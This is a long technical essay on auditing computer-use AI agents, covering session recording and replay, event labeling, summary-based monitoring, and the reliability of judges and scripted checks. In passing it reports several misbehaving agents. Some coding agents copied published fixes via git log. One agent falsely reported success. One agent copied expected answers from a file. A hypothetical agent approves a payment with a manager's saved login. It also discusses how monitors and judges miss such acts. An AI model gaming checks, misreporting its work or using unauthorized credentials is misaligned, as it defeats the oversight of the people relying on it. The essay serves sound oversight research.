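Lighter tools record less of a session, so they can reproduce less of it. VALERA, the Android tool in *Versatile yet Lightweight Record and Replay for Android* (2015), records what RERAN captured plus network input, more sensors and the order of internal events. In tests on 50 popular apps, it slowed them by only about 1%. For an agent that works in a browser, recording the network replies is probably the best first step, because much of what changes on a web page comes from the server.

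### Stating the expected result separately

A re-execution that runs to the end shows only that the steps were possible. Determining whether the result was correct requires a separate check, which testers call a test oracle. A complete and reliable oracle is often hard to build, and this is known as the test oracle problem. According to Molnar's replayability study, typical record-and-replay tools can detect little more than crashes and error windows, and approving the wrong invoice causes neither.

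In Barista, the tester states the expected result during the recording. In one example, the tester presses 5, ÷, 0 and = on a calculator, then adds a check that the display shows "ERROR". The tool stores the check separately from the presses.

In the Barista study, five of the 215 tests failed because the volunteer had recorded the wrong expectation, for instance by checking the wrong element. The volunteers also had to leave out 11 checks that didn't concern the screen directly, such as whether an alarm rang. With a rival tool, they replaced 48 checks because they couldn't find a way to record the originals. For example, they checked that a button was enabled instead of clickable. An auditor should therefore write down the expected result before choosing a tool to check it.

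The faults an oracle can find also depend on what it checks. In the study by Coppola and colleagues, an image test detected an empty entry in a drop-down menu because it compared a picture of the entire menu. The matching locator test missed the empty entry because it checked only the text of the entries.

For the invoice task, the expected result might be:

- Invoice 4471 changes from pending to approved once, for $1,240.
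- The agent changes no other invoice.
- The program's warning about new bank details stays switched on.

None of these refers to a click, so they apply whatever route the agent takes. A script can check the first two against the accounting program's own records, and a model acting as a judge could look for less predictable side effects. *EchoPath* also separates steps from results. Every click can succeed while the task fails, so a recorded session becomes available for reuse only after an outside check of the finished work.

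### Re-running an agent under changed conditions

A tester normally starts from a correct session. Coppola and colleagues, for example, created each test after the task had run properly. If a later run departs from the recording, either the test or the program needs attention. The scripted bots many offices use also follow a path somebody approved in advance. A computer-use agent chooses its own path, so the recording may be of a mistake, which a perfect replay would only repeat. If the agent takes different steps next time, it may have found another correct route.

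Repairing a broken recording is also riskier in an audit than in testing. Zhang and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the code, error message and screenshot for each of the 98 recordings that had failed a second time, and it found a working repair for 81. They counted a repair as working if any of up to five suggestions got the test past the failed step. This helps a tester, but it doesn't prove that the repaired step acts on the same thing as the original. An auditor should keep the original step and label the repair as a new action that the audited agent didn't choose.

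An auditor learns the most from re-execution by changing one condition and keeping the rest the same, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did with locators. To investigate the $9,860 payment, an auditor could restore the snapshot, hold back the colleague's new invoice and send the recorded click. If the click now approves 4471, the new row changed which invoice the click approved. The agent doesn't need to decide again for this test, because the model had already chosen the click when the row arrived.

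The next step is harder to replay because, with 4471 approved, the agent's next screenshot would differ from the recorded one, and the recording contains no response to it. *RagHarnessDebugger* (2026), a system for auditing agents that retrieve documents, accepts a replay under a changed condition only if the recorded outputs cover everything the alternative decision depends on, so it excludes any replay that would need an unrecorded model response. The same rule should apply to server replies, because a replay tool that answered a request to approve 4471 with the saved confirmation for 4417 would be fabricating an event.

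Past that point, the auditor has to run the model again, assuming the provider still offers the same version. This is a new experiment and not a replay, because a model can respond differently to the same screen. A single run therefore proves very little. If an agent makes a certain mistake 2% of the time, the chance that 20 independent runs all avoid it is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

An auditor could easily see 20 correct payments in a row from an agent that really did make the mistake in the original session.

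## Turning raw events into a readable account of actions

Replaying even one click properly takes work, and reading the whole record is rarely practical, so an auditor needs a way to find the clicks worth replaying. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 people doing tasks such as analysing data and designing a logo, and the average recording contained 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions. Agents took about 34 steps, but a company may run thousands of agent tasks a month.

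A semantic annotation is a label that describes what an input event did in the application's terms, such as "approved invoice 4471". *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (2022) divides such a label into an action type and a target object, and adds the user and the task as context. A raw click log contains the action type but not the target, which must come from another source.

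### Where a label can come from

A recorder can label a click by checking the accessibility tree or the DOM at the moment of the click. *Work2Skill* (2026) describes a recorder that does this while people demonstrate tasks. After each click or drag on a Linux desktop, it looks up the element under the pointer and saves a label such as "push button - Calendar".

These labels depend on the names that the program's developers provided. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (Verma and Counts, 2026) uses website logs in which some clicks landed on elements named only "[svg]" or "[path]", which are pieces of a drawing. Timing can also make a label wrong. By default, the *Work2Skill* recorder samples the whole tree every two seconds, and if it has no target for a click, it can take one from an accessibility event up to three seconds away. If a colleague's new invoice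 moves the list during that time, the label may have the wrong number. The recorder doesn't look up targets for key presses. Even a correct label describes only what the agent pressed, so "Approve" looks the same whether the server accepts or rejects the approval.

A vision model can instead compare images from before and after the event. *Read It, Don't Watch It* (2023) does something similar for software testers by automatically captioning recordings of bugs. Early results were poor for anything but simple clicks. In *GUI Action Narrator* (2024), a system using GPT-4o scored 52.6 for left clicks and 21.4 for drags. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer model the screenshots from before and after each event, and the model reports what the person did, to which item and in which program. For example, a click at (1900.8, 29.5) becomes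 "bring the Codex app to the foreground".

The two images can show an action's effect, which a button's name can't. But the model may credit the agent with a change that a colleague made, or miss a result that appears late or outside the visible area. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) points out that a screenshot can also omit stacked dialog boxes and half-finished typing. If the "before" image is the one the agent used to choose its action, the screen may have changed before the click, and the model may describe the click based on the outdated image.

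The agent's own explanation is usually the easiest label to read because it includes a purpose. But it can reflect what the agent intended and still be wrong about what it did. *One Step, Four Clocks* points out that an action that suited the observed screen may be out of date when it runs. The agent may also miss its target. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) counts a failure as a grounding error only when the agent's reasoning identifies the right target and the action misses it, so in every such error the explanation names something the agent didn't click.

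*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) finds that phone agents sometimes click the wrong thing after sound reasoning and the right thing after faulty reasoning. An auditor who trusted their explanations would miss some bad clicks and fault some good ones. One false label can also lead to more, because agents sometimes carry on as if an action had changed the page when it hadn't, according to *MobiFlow* (2026).

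The application's own log is usually the best evidence of effects, because it comes from the program that made the change, but it is much weaker evidence of how the change came about. *Empowering End-users with Object-aware Processes* (2021) examines the log of a system in which students submitted exercises. Each entry links an operation, such as GetForm, to a user and an object. One user's entries begin directly at an exercise sheet, and the paper infers that this user had bookmarked it, but a link in an email could have produced the same entry. An application may also log actions it took automatically, and it may log nothing when a click changes only a browser setting.

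### One sequence, four accounts

In this version of the invoice example, the accounting program asks after each approval whether to email the supplier a payment notice. The agent sends three inputs: a click on a small bell icon, a click meant to approve invoice 4471, and a press of Enter. A colleague's new row has again moved the list, so the second click lands on invoice 4417 instead.

| Source | Bell icon | Approve | Enter |
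|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Clicked a button with no name | Clicked Approve in the row for 4417 | No target |
| Vision model | Closed a banner | Approved invoice 4471 | Closed a dialog box |
| Agent's explanation | "Clear this notification" | "Approve invoice 4471" | "Confirm the payment" |
| Application's log | No entry | 4417 approved, $9,860 | Payment notice emailed to 4417's supplier |
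| What happened | Turned off warnings about changed bank details | Approved the wrong invoice | Told the wrong supplier to expect money |

For the Approve click, two sources point to invoice 4471 and two to invoice 4417. The auditor shouldn't treat this as a tie, because the agent and the vision model both relied on the same outdated screenshot, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than either one alone. If the recorder had also used a tree snapshot from two seconds earlier, three of the four sources would have agreed on the wrong invoice.

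Each source is better used for what it can observe. The tree is best for establishing what the agent pressed, the application's log for what changed, and the agent's explanation for what it meant to do. Mistakes then show up as mismatches between the sources.

The bell icon is a harder case because no source has the right label and the sources don't contradict each other, so nothing prompts the auditor to look again. An accurate label would be "clicked an unnamed bell icon; a banner closed; other effects unknown". For the Enter key, the label "closed a dialog box" is true but leaves out the email.

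*Work2Skill* gives some evidence that the sources complement each other. A model used the recordings to write instructions for 64 tasks, and an agent then followed them. With all the sources, the agent averaged 85.3 out of 100. Removing the still images, the element descriptions or the raw input log lowered the average by 5.0 to 10.6 points. The test measured how useful the instructions were, so it is only indirect evidence about the accuracy of the labels.

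### From events to steps and tasks

Even with a perfect label on every event, a long session would be tedious to read. Companies had this problem before agents existed, when they wanted to find office work that bots could take over. Robotic process mining is a family of methods for finding repetitive routines in recordings of employees' work. In the process that *Discovering executable routine specifications from user interaction logs* (2021) describes, software:

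1. records interactions, such as selecting a spreadsheet cell
2. removes irrelevant ones, such as misclicks
3. cuts the log into segments
4. looks for sequences that recur across the segments
5. picks out the routines that a bot could perform.

Interaction logs are difficult to divide into separate routines because their entries usually lack a case identifier, such as an order number. Ordinary process mining relies on these identifiers to reconstruct a procedure from business records. Leno, Augusto and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Candidate Routines for Robotic Process Automation From Unsegmented UI Logs*, point out that an interaction log is usually one unbroken sequence, with stray events both between routines and inside them. *Accurate and Noise-Tolerant Extraction of Routine Logs in Robotic Process Automation* (2025) deals with this by finding each execution of a routine and grouping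 executions of the same type, so that process mining software can work on each group separately.

Auditors can borrow the segmentation but should be wary of the filtering. Process mining is designed to find repeated behavior, so the software can discard as noise the kind of single event an auditor is often looking for, such as a misclick that paid the wrong supplier.

Newer methods use language models to group events by meaning. Wang, Shao and colleagues first merged consecutive key presses and scrolls, and combined two clicks within 0.1 seconds into a double-click. These merges alone reduced the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981. Their software then split the recording wherever the screen changed sharply, and a model rejoined neighbouring pieces that served the same goal. For example, "adjust column width", "bold header row" and "add borders" became "apply formatting to data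 sheet". The researchers found the results more accurate when the model named the small steps first and derived the larger goals from them.

They then checked whether the actions in each step matched its stated goal. On average, 92.8% of steps passed in the human recordings and 95.6% in the agents' recordings. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the model that wrote the goals also did the checking, and it saw a screenshot only once every ten actions. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with human ones, at 0.637 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

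Jiang, Wang and colleagues use more levels, grouping events into semantic actions that each make one meaningful change, grouping those actions into activities with a local objective, and assigning each activity to a task. Their software finds semantic actions by working backward through the recording, because only later events confirm that a change is complete. It finds activities by working forward, because the earlier context shows when someone started on a new objective.

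A person may switch between several tasks in one session, so the software keeps a profile of each task that includes identifiers such as file names and web addresses. To test the software, the researchers cut recordings of separate work sessions into pieces and shuffled them together, up to 15 sessions at a time. The software's grouping scored 0.974, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Real audits may be harder because the tasks can be much more alike. Paying invoice 4471 and paying invoice 4417 differ only in a few digits, while data analysis and design involve different programs and files.

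Descriptions of individual steps were less reliable than the grouping. One judge model, GPT-5.5, accepted 74.9% of them, compared with 30.3% for an earlier method. Another, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted 87.8% and 68.6%. If errors were independent, the chance that a ten-step account contained none would be

0.749¹⁰ ≈ 6% by the stricter judge, or 0.878¹⁰ ≈ 27% by the more lenient one

Errors probably cluster, which would make flawless accounts more common than this. GPT-5.5 accepted 79.9% of descriptions where the work went smoothly and 66.7% where the person was correcting an error. An auditor is likely to be most interested in the error corrections.

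### How the account's layout helps its readers

A correct account can still be hard to use. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people about agents that run commands and install software on a personal computer. Participants wanted to find out afterwards what an agent had changed, and warnings beforehand didn't meet that need. Peng and Li designed an interface, AgentTrace, around five types of record. The table's last column applies these types to the mistaken approval.

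| Record | What it contains | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | One operation, with its order and status | Approved an invoice; succeeded |
| Resource | Anything the agent touched | Invoice 4417 |
| Authority | The tool, account and permission involved | Agent's own login; no manager's approval |
| Trigger | What led to the action | The clerk's instruction to pay 4471 |
| Persistence delta | What remains changed afterwards | 4417 approved for $9,860 |

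The interface opens with a timeline of steps, such as "install dependencies", and a reader can expand each step to see its operations. Other views list the resources, permissions, triggers and lasting changes.

Twelve people reviewed three invented sessions, using AgentTrace and a more conventional report that combined a chat-style summary with a simplified log. They answered 84.7% of factual questions correctly with AgentTrace, compared with 61.3% with the conventional report. They also found an average of 3.8 of five planted risky actions with AgentTrace, compared with 2.1. With the conventional report, they tended to notice that the agent had installed packages but miss that it had opened a network port or edited a configuration file.

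The study leaves out the hardest part of describing what a clicking agent did, which is working out what a click at, say, (612, 418) meant. Its sessions involved files, packages and services, where operations such as installing a package already have names, and AgentTrace was a mock-up with prepared records. The study therefore shows that a good layout helps when the labels are right, but doesn't test what happens when a label is wrong. Participants' confidence in judging safety rose from 3.1 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale, and a clear layout might make them just as confident in a false label.

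The gain may also come partly from extra information, since the conventional report's log was simplified. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate these effects better in *Atlas*. They asked 14 researchers to review long runs in which an agent had searched the literature and carried out experiments. The researchers always had the full transcript and all the outputs. In one condition, they also had Atlas, which displays the run as a tree with the goal at its root, the agent's decisions as branches, and links to what each decision produced.

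Participants' median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, although the transcript contained the same rejected options. Participants had trouble finding those options in a long sequence. The ratings measure how well people felt they understood the run, and Suh and colleagues didn't test whether that understanding was correct. Three of the 14 participants preferred the ordinary workspace for keeping track of their place.

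A similar tree could help with the invoice. With "pay invoice 4471" at the root and an approval of 4417 at the end of a branch, the mismatch would be hard to miss. But a tree built from the agent's explanations would have 4471 in both places.

### Patterns that appear only across sessions

Some misuse isn't visible in any one session. Someone who asks an agent to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which makes money from fake clicks on advertisements. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use this example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025) to explain how Anthropic monitors its computer-use feature.

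In their method, a model first summarizes each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world outcomes. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions. It has a list of harms to look for but may also flag others. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't explicitly cover.

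A company could use the same method on its own agents. Ten payments of $900 to one supplier would each pass the $1,000 approval rule, but a report covering all ten might show that somebody was splitting a $9,000 bill.

Anthropic's staff compared summaries written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions. They judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. A summary passed if it was "mostly" accurate, so minor errors were allowed. That standard is sensible for finding scams but too loose for checking payments. If a summary gave the invoice number as 4471 instead of 4417, a reader could still tell that the user was an ordinary business but would miss the mistake. Sumers and colleagues have no equivalent figures for the reports on overall patterns, though they found those reports highly reliable in use.

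Later work supports using the method to detect misuse. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gave computer-use agents malicious tasks and found that monitors caught more of them when using hierarchical summaries than when judging each step alongside the agent's reasoning. The improvement was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure counts only malicious tasks caught, not false alarms.

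*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) uses summaries while the agent is still working. After each action, a model condenses the action and the screens before and after it into a short description. These descriptions replace the old screenshots when a checker decides whether the next action fits the user's task. This saves a lot of tokens, but makes an early error hard to correct. If the description of the Approve click wrongly gives the invoice number as 4471, the checker has no earlier screenshot that could reveal the mistake.

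### When a summary hides the decisive click

A summary must leave things out, and it may omit the one click that matters. "The agent cleared a notification and approved an invoice" is a true summary of the three inputs in the example, but it omits the disabled warnings, the invoice number and the email.

Verma and Counts want to know what people generally do in a program, so their method drops unimportant actions early. They treat this omission as a benefit, and for their purpose it is. They tested the method on 2,022 web tasks with a 2024 model, and the generated descriptions were very similar in meaning to the real ones, with an average score of 0.91. For a task that involved adding four items from a shop's personal care category to a list, the generated description included the shop and the category but not the number. A description with two digits of an invoice number swapped would probably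 also score well.

A model may also see the decisive action and fail to recognize it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) studied coding agents that were supposed to fix a known software problem. Some ran "git log", a command that lists a project's past changes, and copied the published fix from the history. Claude Opus 4.6 called one such action "a routine investigation step". It recognized what was wrong with the action only after the researchers gave it the report describing the software problem.

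However, summaries helped people find the same behaviour. Hodoscope summarizes every action separately, groups similar summaries on a map, and highlights the groups that are more common for one agent than for others. Only 79 of one agent's 4,006 actions used git log, but they formed a visible cluster. A reviewer who followed the tool's suggested order would reach a cheating action after about three actions, compared with about 31 if the tool skipped the summaries. The map works because the agent cheated repeatedly, whereas a single click on a bell icon would not form a cluster.

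The best reply to the objection is to link each statement in a summary to the event and frame that support it. In Hodoscope, a reviewer can click any point on the map to read the original action. Anthropic's reviewers open the interactions that a report cites, along with a random sample of others. But a decisive click usually isn't typical, so representative interactions are likely to miss it. Random sampling doesn't help much either, since ten steps chosen at random from a 121-step task have only an 8% chance of including a particular step.

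The link should open the browser's record of the element hit, the accounting entry, and the frame captured just before the click rather than the outdated screenshot the agent reasoned from. *Work2Skill* stores the time difference between each image and its event, so a reader can tell when the match is only approximate.

Links of this kind expose false statements but not omissions, because a missing statement has no link to follow. To find omissions, the auditor also needs links from every event to the statement that covers it. Jiang, Wang and colleagues impose a similar rule on their task models, requiring every activity to appear in exactly one place at the lowest level of the tree. Software could apply the rule to raw events and to changes in the system of record, and list anything the account omits.

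A vague statement could still satisfy the rule, as "cleared a notification" does for the bell icon. To prevent this, the account could give a separate line to every change in the system of record, every click on an unidentified element and every event whose sources disagree. For the three inputs in the example, the result might be:

| Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Clicked an unnamed bell icon; a banner about bank details closed; other effects unknown | Turn 8; frames before and after |
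| Approved invoice 4417 for $9,860; the agent's stated target was 4471 | Turn 9; frame at dispatch; element hit; accounting entry |
| Emailed a payment notice to 4417's supplier | Turn 10; frame at dispatch; accounting entry |

The "unknown" in the top row is worth keeping, because it gives the auditor a reason to check the program's warning settings.

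## Judging from the record whether the task was done

Even with an accurate account of a session, somebody has to decide whether the agent did what the user asked. A person can do this for a few runs. For thousands, companies and researchers use a judge, which is a model that reads the record and gives a verdict, or a programmatic check, which is a script that tests the end state. Either can accept a run that failed (a false positive) or reject one that succeeded (a false negative).

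Suppose the agent approves invoice 4417 by mistake, notices that 4471 is still on the unpaid list and approves that one too. The clerk gets the payment they asked for, but the agent has also approved $9,860 that nobody requested. The verdict will probably depend on the evidence:

| Evidence | What it shows | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 4471 is no longer on the unpaid list | Success |
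| Whole trajectory | The row for 4417 disappears partway through | Failure, if the judge notices |
| Check on invoice 4471 | Approved once, for $1,240 | Success |
| Comparison of the whole ledger before and after | Two approvals | Failure |

### The final screenshot

The method that takes the least work is to give a model the instruction and the last screenshot. In *CUAAudit*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this with five models on three benchmarks, one for each major desktop operating system. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the benchmark's own.

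| Judge | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 71% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 75% | 79% |
| Best of three small open models | 87% | 69% | 73% |

The judges also disagreed with one another. Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.76 on macOS, 0.71 on Linux and 0.66 on Windows, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sumyk and Kosovan attribute much of the disagreement to tasks whose result depends on hidden settings, background effects or messages that have already disappeared. On these tasks each judge has to guess, and different guesses can both be reasonable. Sumyk and Kosovan suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the case needs more evidence.

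These models date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models read a screenshot. But even a perfect reading of the last screenshot wouldn't reveal that 4417 used to be on the list.

Lù and colleagues' AgentHorizon benchmark includes a harder test of the same method. A judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot accepted 41% of the valid runs and 43% of the invalid ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. The results probably differ from Sumyk and Kosovan's because the agents failed in different ways. An agent that gets stuck often leaves visibly unfinished work, whereas every AgentHorizon recording shows somebody competently finishing a task, though not always the one in the instruction.

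### The whole trajectory

A judge given the entire run no longer lacks evidence, but it has to find the relevant parts. In an early test, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels for 1,302 runs by web agents. Most of these judges read the agent's reasoning and actions along with the final page. None had a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the runs each judge accepted were failures.

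Many of the judge's errors came from accepting the agent's account. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. In another, the agent misread a product's position in a grid and opened the wrong product, and the judge repeated the misreading.

More images help only if the judge can use them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, tested the open model Qwen3-VL 8B on recordings of people using Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The model was right 55.0% of the time when given the last screenshot and a short list of actions, but only 48.5% of the time when given every screenshot at low resolution. A sharper video with one frame per step raised its accuracy to 69.0%, and training it on such videos raised it further, to 84.0%. About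 half of the improvement over the last screenshot came from training. Across all their tests, the trained model was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the much larger GPT-5.2.

### Near misses in long recordings

AgentHorizon tests whether judges can recognize a run that looks complete but doesn't match the request. Its annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves doing both tasks. Each recording is a valid example for its own instruction and an invalid one for the other. If the task were paying an invoice, an invalid example could pair the instruction "pay invoice 4471" with a recording of someone paying invoice 4417.

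In one real case, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle. The 115-step recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it exactly as requested. A judge has to notice the wrong shape among more than a hundred screenshots of otherwise correct work.

The annotators made 850 recordings, which gave 850 valid and 850 invalid candidates. Reviewers kept all the invalid ones but removed 327 of the valid ones because they couldn't settle their doubts about whether the recording satisfied its own instruction. That left 1,373 items. Judging these runs is evidently hard for people too. The review took about three hours of work per recording over several passes, although the average recording lasts only 12 minutes.

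Lù and colleagues set aside 162 items for development and divided the rest by difficulty. Three open models each judged every item eight times, and the 528 items with at most 18 correct verdicts out of 24 formed the hard set. The main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of valid runs a judge accepts and the share of invalid runs it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

Some judges received every step at once, with the screenshots shrunk. Others worked as agents that could search the record and choose which screenshots to open.

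| Judge | Method | Valid runs accepted | Invalid runs rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard set | Balanced accuracy, easier set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Search | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Search | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | All at once | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Search | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
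| Qwen 3.6 27B | Search | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

Judges with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro with search and Qwen 3.6 27B without it differ by only 0.1 points on that measure, but Gemini accepted about one in ten invalid runs and Qwen accepted nearly four in ten. For payments, this difference matters more than balanced accuracy.

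Searching helped GPT-5.5 a great deal, made little difference to Gemini and hurt Qwen. GPT-5.5 may have improved because a searching judge could open full-size screenshots, while the shrunken ones were too small to show fine print. But the two methods also differed in their software and in how they managed the model's memory, so the experiment can't show the cause. The software alone can matter a lot, since Qwen's balanced accuracy was 70.4% in one agent harness and 51.2% in another.

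A judge that searches the record also sees only part of the evidence. GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots per run, and Claude Opus 4.7 opened eight. Both chose screenshots after reading the list of actions, so they may never check a click that looks routine in that list against its screenshot. GPT-5.5's verdicts cost about $0.40 each, so judging every run is affordable, but not every verdict can be trusted.

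The hard set probably overstates how often a judge would err in ordinary use, because it contains only near misses that the researchers selected for being difficult. It has no crashes, loops or half-finished tasks, which are usually easier to recognize. For invoices, though, near misses are the main worry.

### Side effects

Approving 4417 on the way to approving 4471 is a side effect, a change the agent was not asked to make. AgentHorizon has 232 items of this kind, in which the agent achieves the goal but also does something harmful or costly. GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and correctly identified the problem as a side effect in 24.1% of these items, compared with 12.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

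GPT-5.5 still rejected most of the runs with side effects, though it often gave the wrong category of mistake. The hard set contains 107 side-effect items among its 301 invalid runs, and GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted only about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected at least about 77 of the 107, or 72%. The verdict alone is enough for discarding bad training data, but an auditor also needs to know what went wrong, such as which payment to reverse.

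Claude Opus 4.7 accepted about 74 invalid runs, so no such guarantee holds for it. In one of those runs, the agent was instructed to update a project board and send a message about the update. The recording shows the message going to a channel that the entire staff could read. Claude accepted the run because the work was complete, but GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Older judges had the opposite problem: they raised too many false alarms. In AgentRewardBench, only about 7% of the runs that a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects really had any. Lù and colleagues had asked the judge to report success, side effects and repetition in a single answer.

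### Process and outcome

An agent can do everything right and still fail, for example because the accounting server is down. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, therefore give each run two marks. The process score measures how well the agent worked, and the outcome is a yes-or-no answer to whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Their system, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, judges web tasks in stages:

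1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, from the instruction alone.
2. It rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, then selects the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the criteria from the agent's actions and again with the selected screenshots, since a mismatch may expose something the agent made up.
4. It looks for side effects the rubric didn't anticipate.
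5. It decides the outcome.

The process score is

*r* = points earned ÷ points available

and leaves out any criterion that turned out not to apply, such as what to do if an item is sold out. If a website blocks the agent and the agent reports this clearly, it can earn full points, but the outcome is still a failure.

In the invoice example, the rubric might award points for finding invoice 4471, checking the amount and approving it, and the agent would earn all of them. Approving invoice 4417 would lower the score only if the verifier checked for side effects, and would normally make the outcome a failure.

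Writing the rubric before looking at the run stops the model from tailoring its criteria to whatever the agent did, but the model can still add requirements that weren't in the task. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. An earlier version of the rubric also required a ticket price and web links, so the agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under the improved rubric, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

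An agent's success rate can differ a lot between the two scores. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 63.5% of the time by the process score and 39.9% by the outcome score. For a payment, the auditor needs the outcome first, because the company has to correct a wrong payment whoever was at fault. The process score is more useful for deciding whether the agent handled the task sensibly, though explaining why an action went wrong takes more evidence.

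Rosset and colleagues compared the outcome verdicts with human labels for 140 runs from Microsoft and 106 from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. They also tested two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with the same underlying model, GPT-5.2.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted, Microsoft | Failed runs accepted, Online-Mind2Web | Good runs rejected, Microsoft | Good runs rejected, Online-Mind2Web |
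|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |
| WebVoyager | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| WebJudge | 7% | 26% | 57% | 29% |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of good ones. This strictness comes partly from the model it uses. With the same rubrics for Microsoft's runs, GPT-5.2 accepted no failures and rejected 28% of good runs, while the earlier GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of failures and rejected 14% of good runs. A company could choose between them based on whether it would rather miss a bad payment or check more good ones.

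### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On the Online-Mind2Web runs, its outcome agreement with human labels was 0.58, and agreement between two people ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. But people gave those labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against the labels they had given before seeing its output, the verifier's agreement was 0.39, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.57. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs that people had first considered successful.

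The verifier may have been right in many of these cases. Of the 34 outcome labels that people changed after reading its reasons, 31 went from success to failure. One annotator had at first accepted a run in which the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. People may also have deferred to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two effects. An auditor who uses a judge should therefore write down a verdict before reading the judge's.

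People can also disagree about what counts as success. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and considered eight to be failures. A judge's measured error rate therefore depends partly on whose definition of success the researchers used.

### Checking the end state with a script

A programmatic check avoids much of this disagreement by stating in advance what must be true at the end. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of software environments for testing agents, the harness waits for the agent to stop, tries to save any open work where that matters, then runs the checking commands on the same machine. The score is the share of checks that pass.

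A script gives the same verdict every time, and a confident report from the agent can't change it. But it doesn't check anything its author left out, which is the test oracle problem again. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at the AI data company Scale measured how serious this can be. They had coding models write 603 checks for office tasks, and every check gave full marks to a correct reference answer. Then they took 38 tasks and corrupted the most important number in each finished document.

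None of the 38 checks failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the wrong number, but it was only one item in a weighted average, so the total score fell by between 0.4% and 10.7%. If the invoice number counted for 5% of a payment's score, paying the wrong supplier would still score 95%.

They recommend requiring an answer to get the most important facts right to pass, whatever its score on the rest, and testing the check by corrupting a correct answer and making sure it no longer passes. Their result concerns checks that models wrote for complicated documents, but a check that invoice 4471 is approved for $1,240 is much easier to get right.

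Judges can also score finished documents unreliably. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. On another task, a judge gave a correct financial memo only 0.5 because the software that prepared the memo for it had left out the charts. The judge marked the missing chart items as correct while reporting that they could not be verified. The score rose to 0.98 when a vision model supplied the charts.

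Scripts also reject successful runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 10.7% had succeeded and another 4.7% involved broken tasks, such as reading the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. In an example from AgentRewardBench, the agent correctly replied in a full sentence that the nearest national park was Acadia, but the script accepted only the park's name.

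The errors varied by type of check. On WebArena, which often compares the text of an answer, Dong and colleagues found that five of 23 runs marked as failures had succeeded. On WorkArena, which checks records and fields in a business application, they found no errors among 24 runs marked as failures. That is encouraging for invoices, since an accounting ledger has the same kind of records. But they reviewed only runs marked as failures, so their results don't show how many bad runs the scripts passed.

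### A correct result from forbidden steps

In one of Scale's tasks, an agent had to write two financial risk reports. It found the file with the expected answers and copied them, and the reports passed. An accounts agent could similarly approve a $1,240 payment with a manager's saved login. The ledger would show a properly approved invoice, and only the trajectory would show that no manager had approved it.

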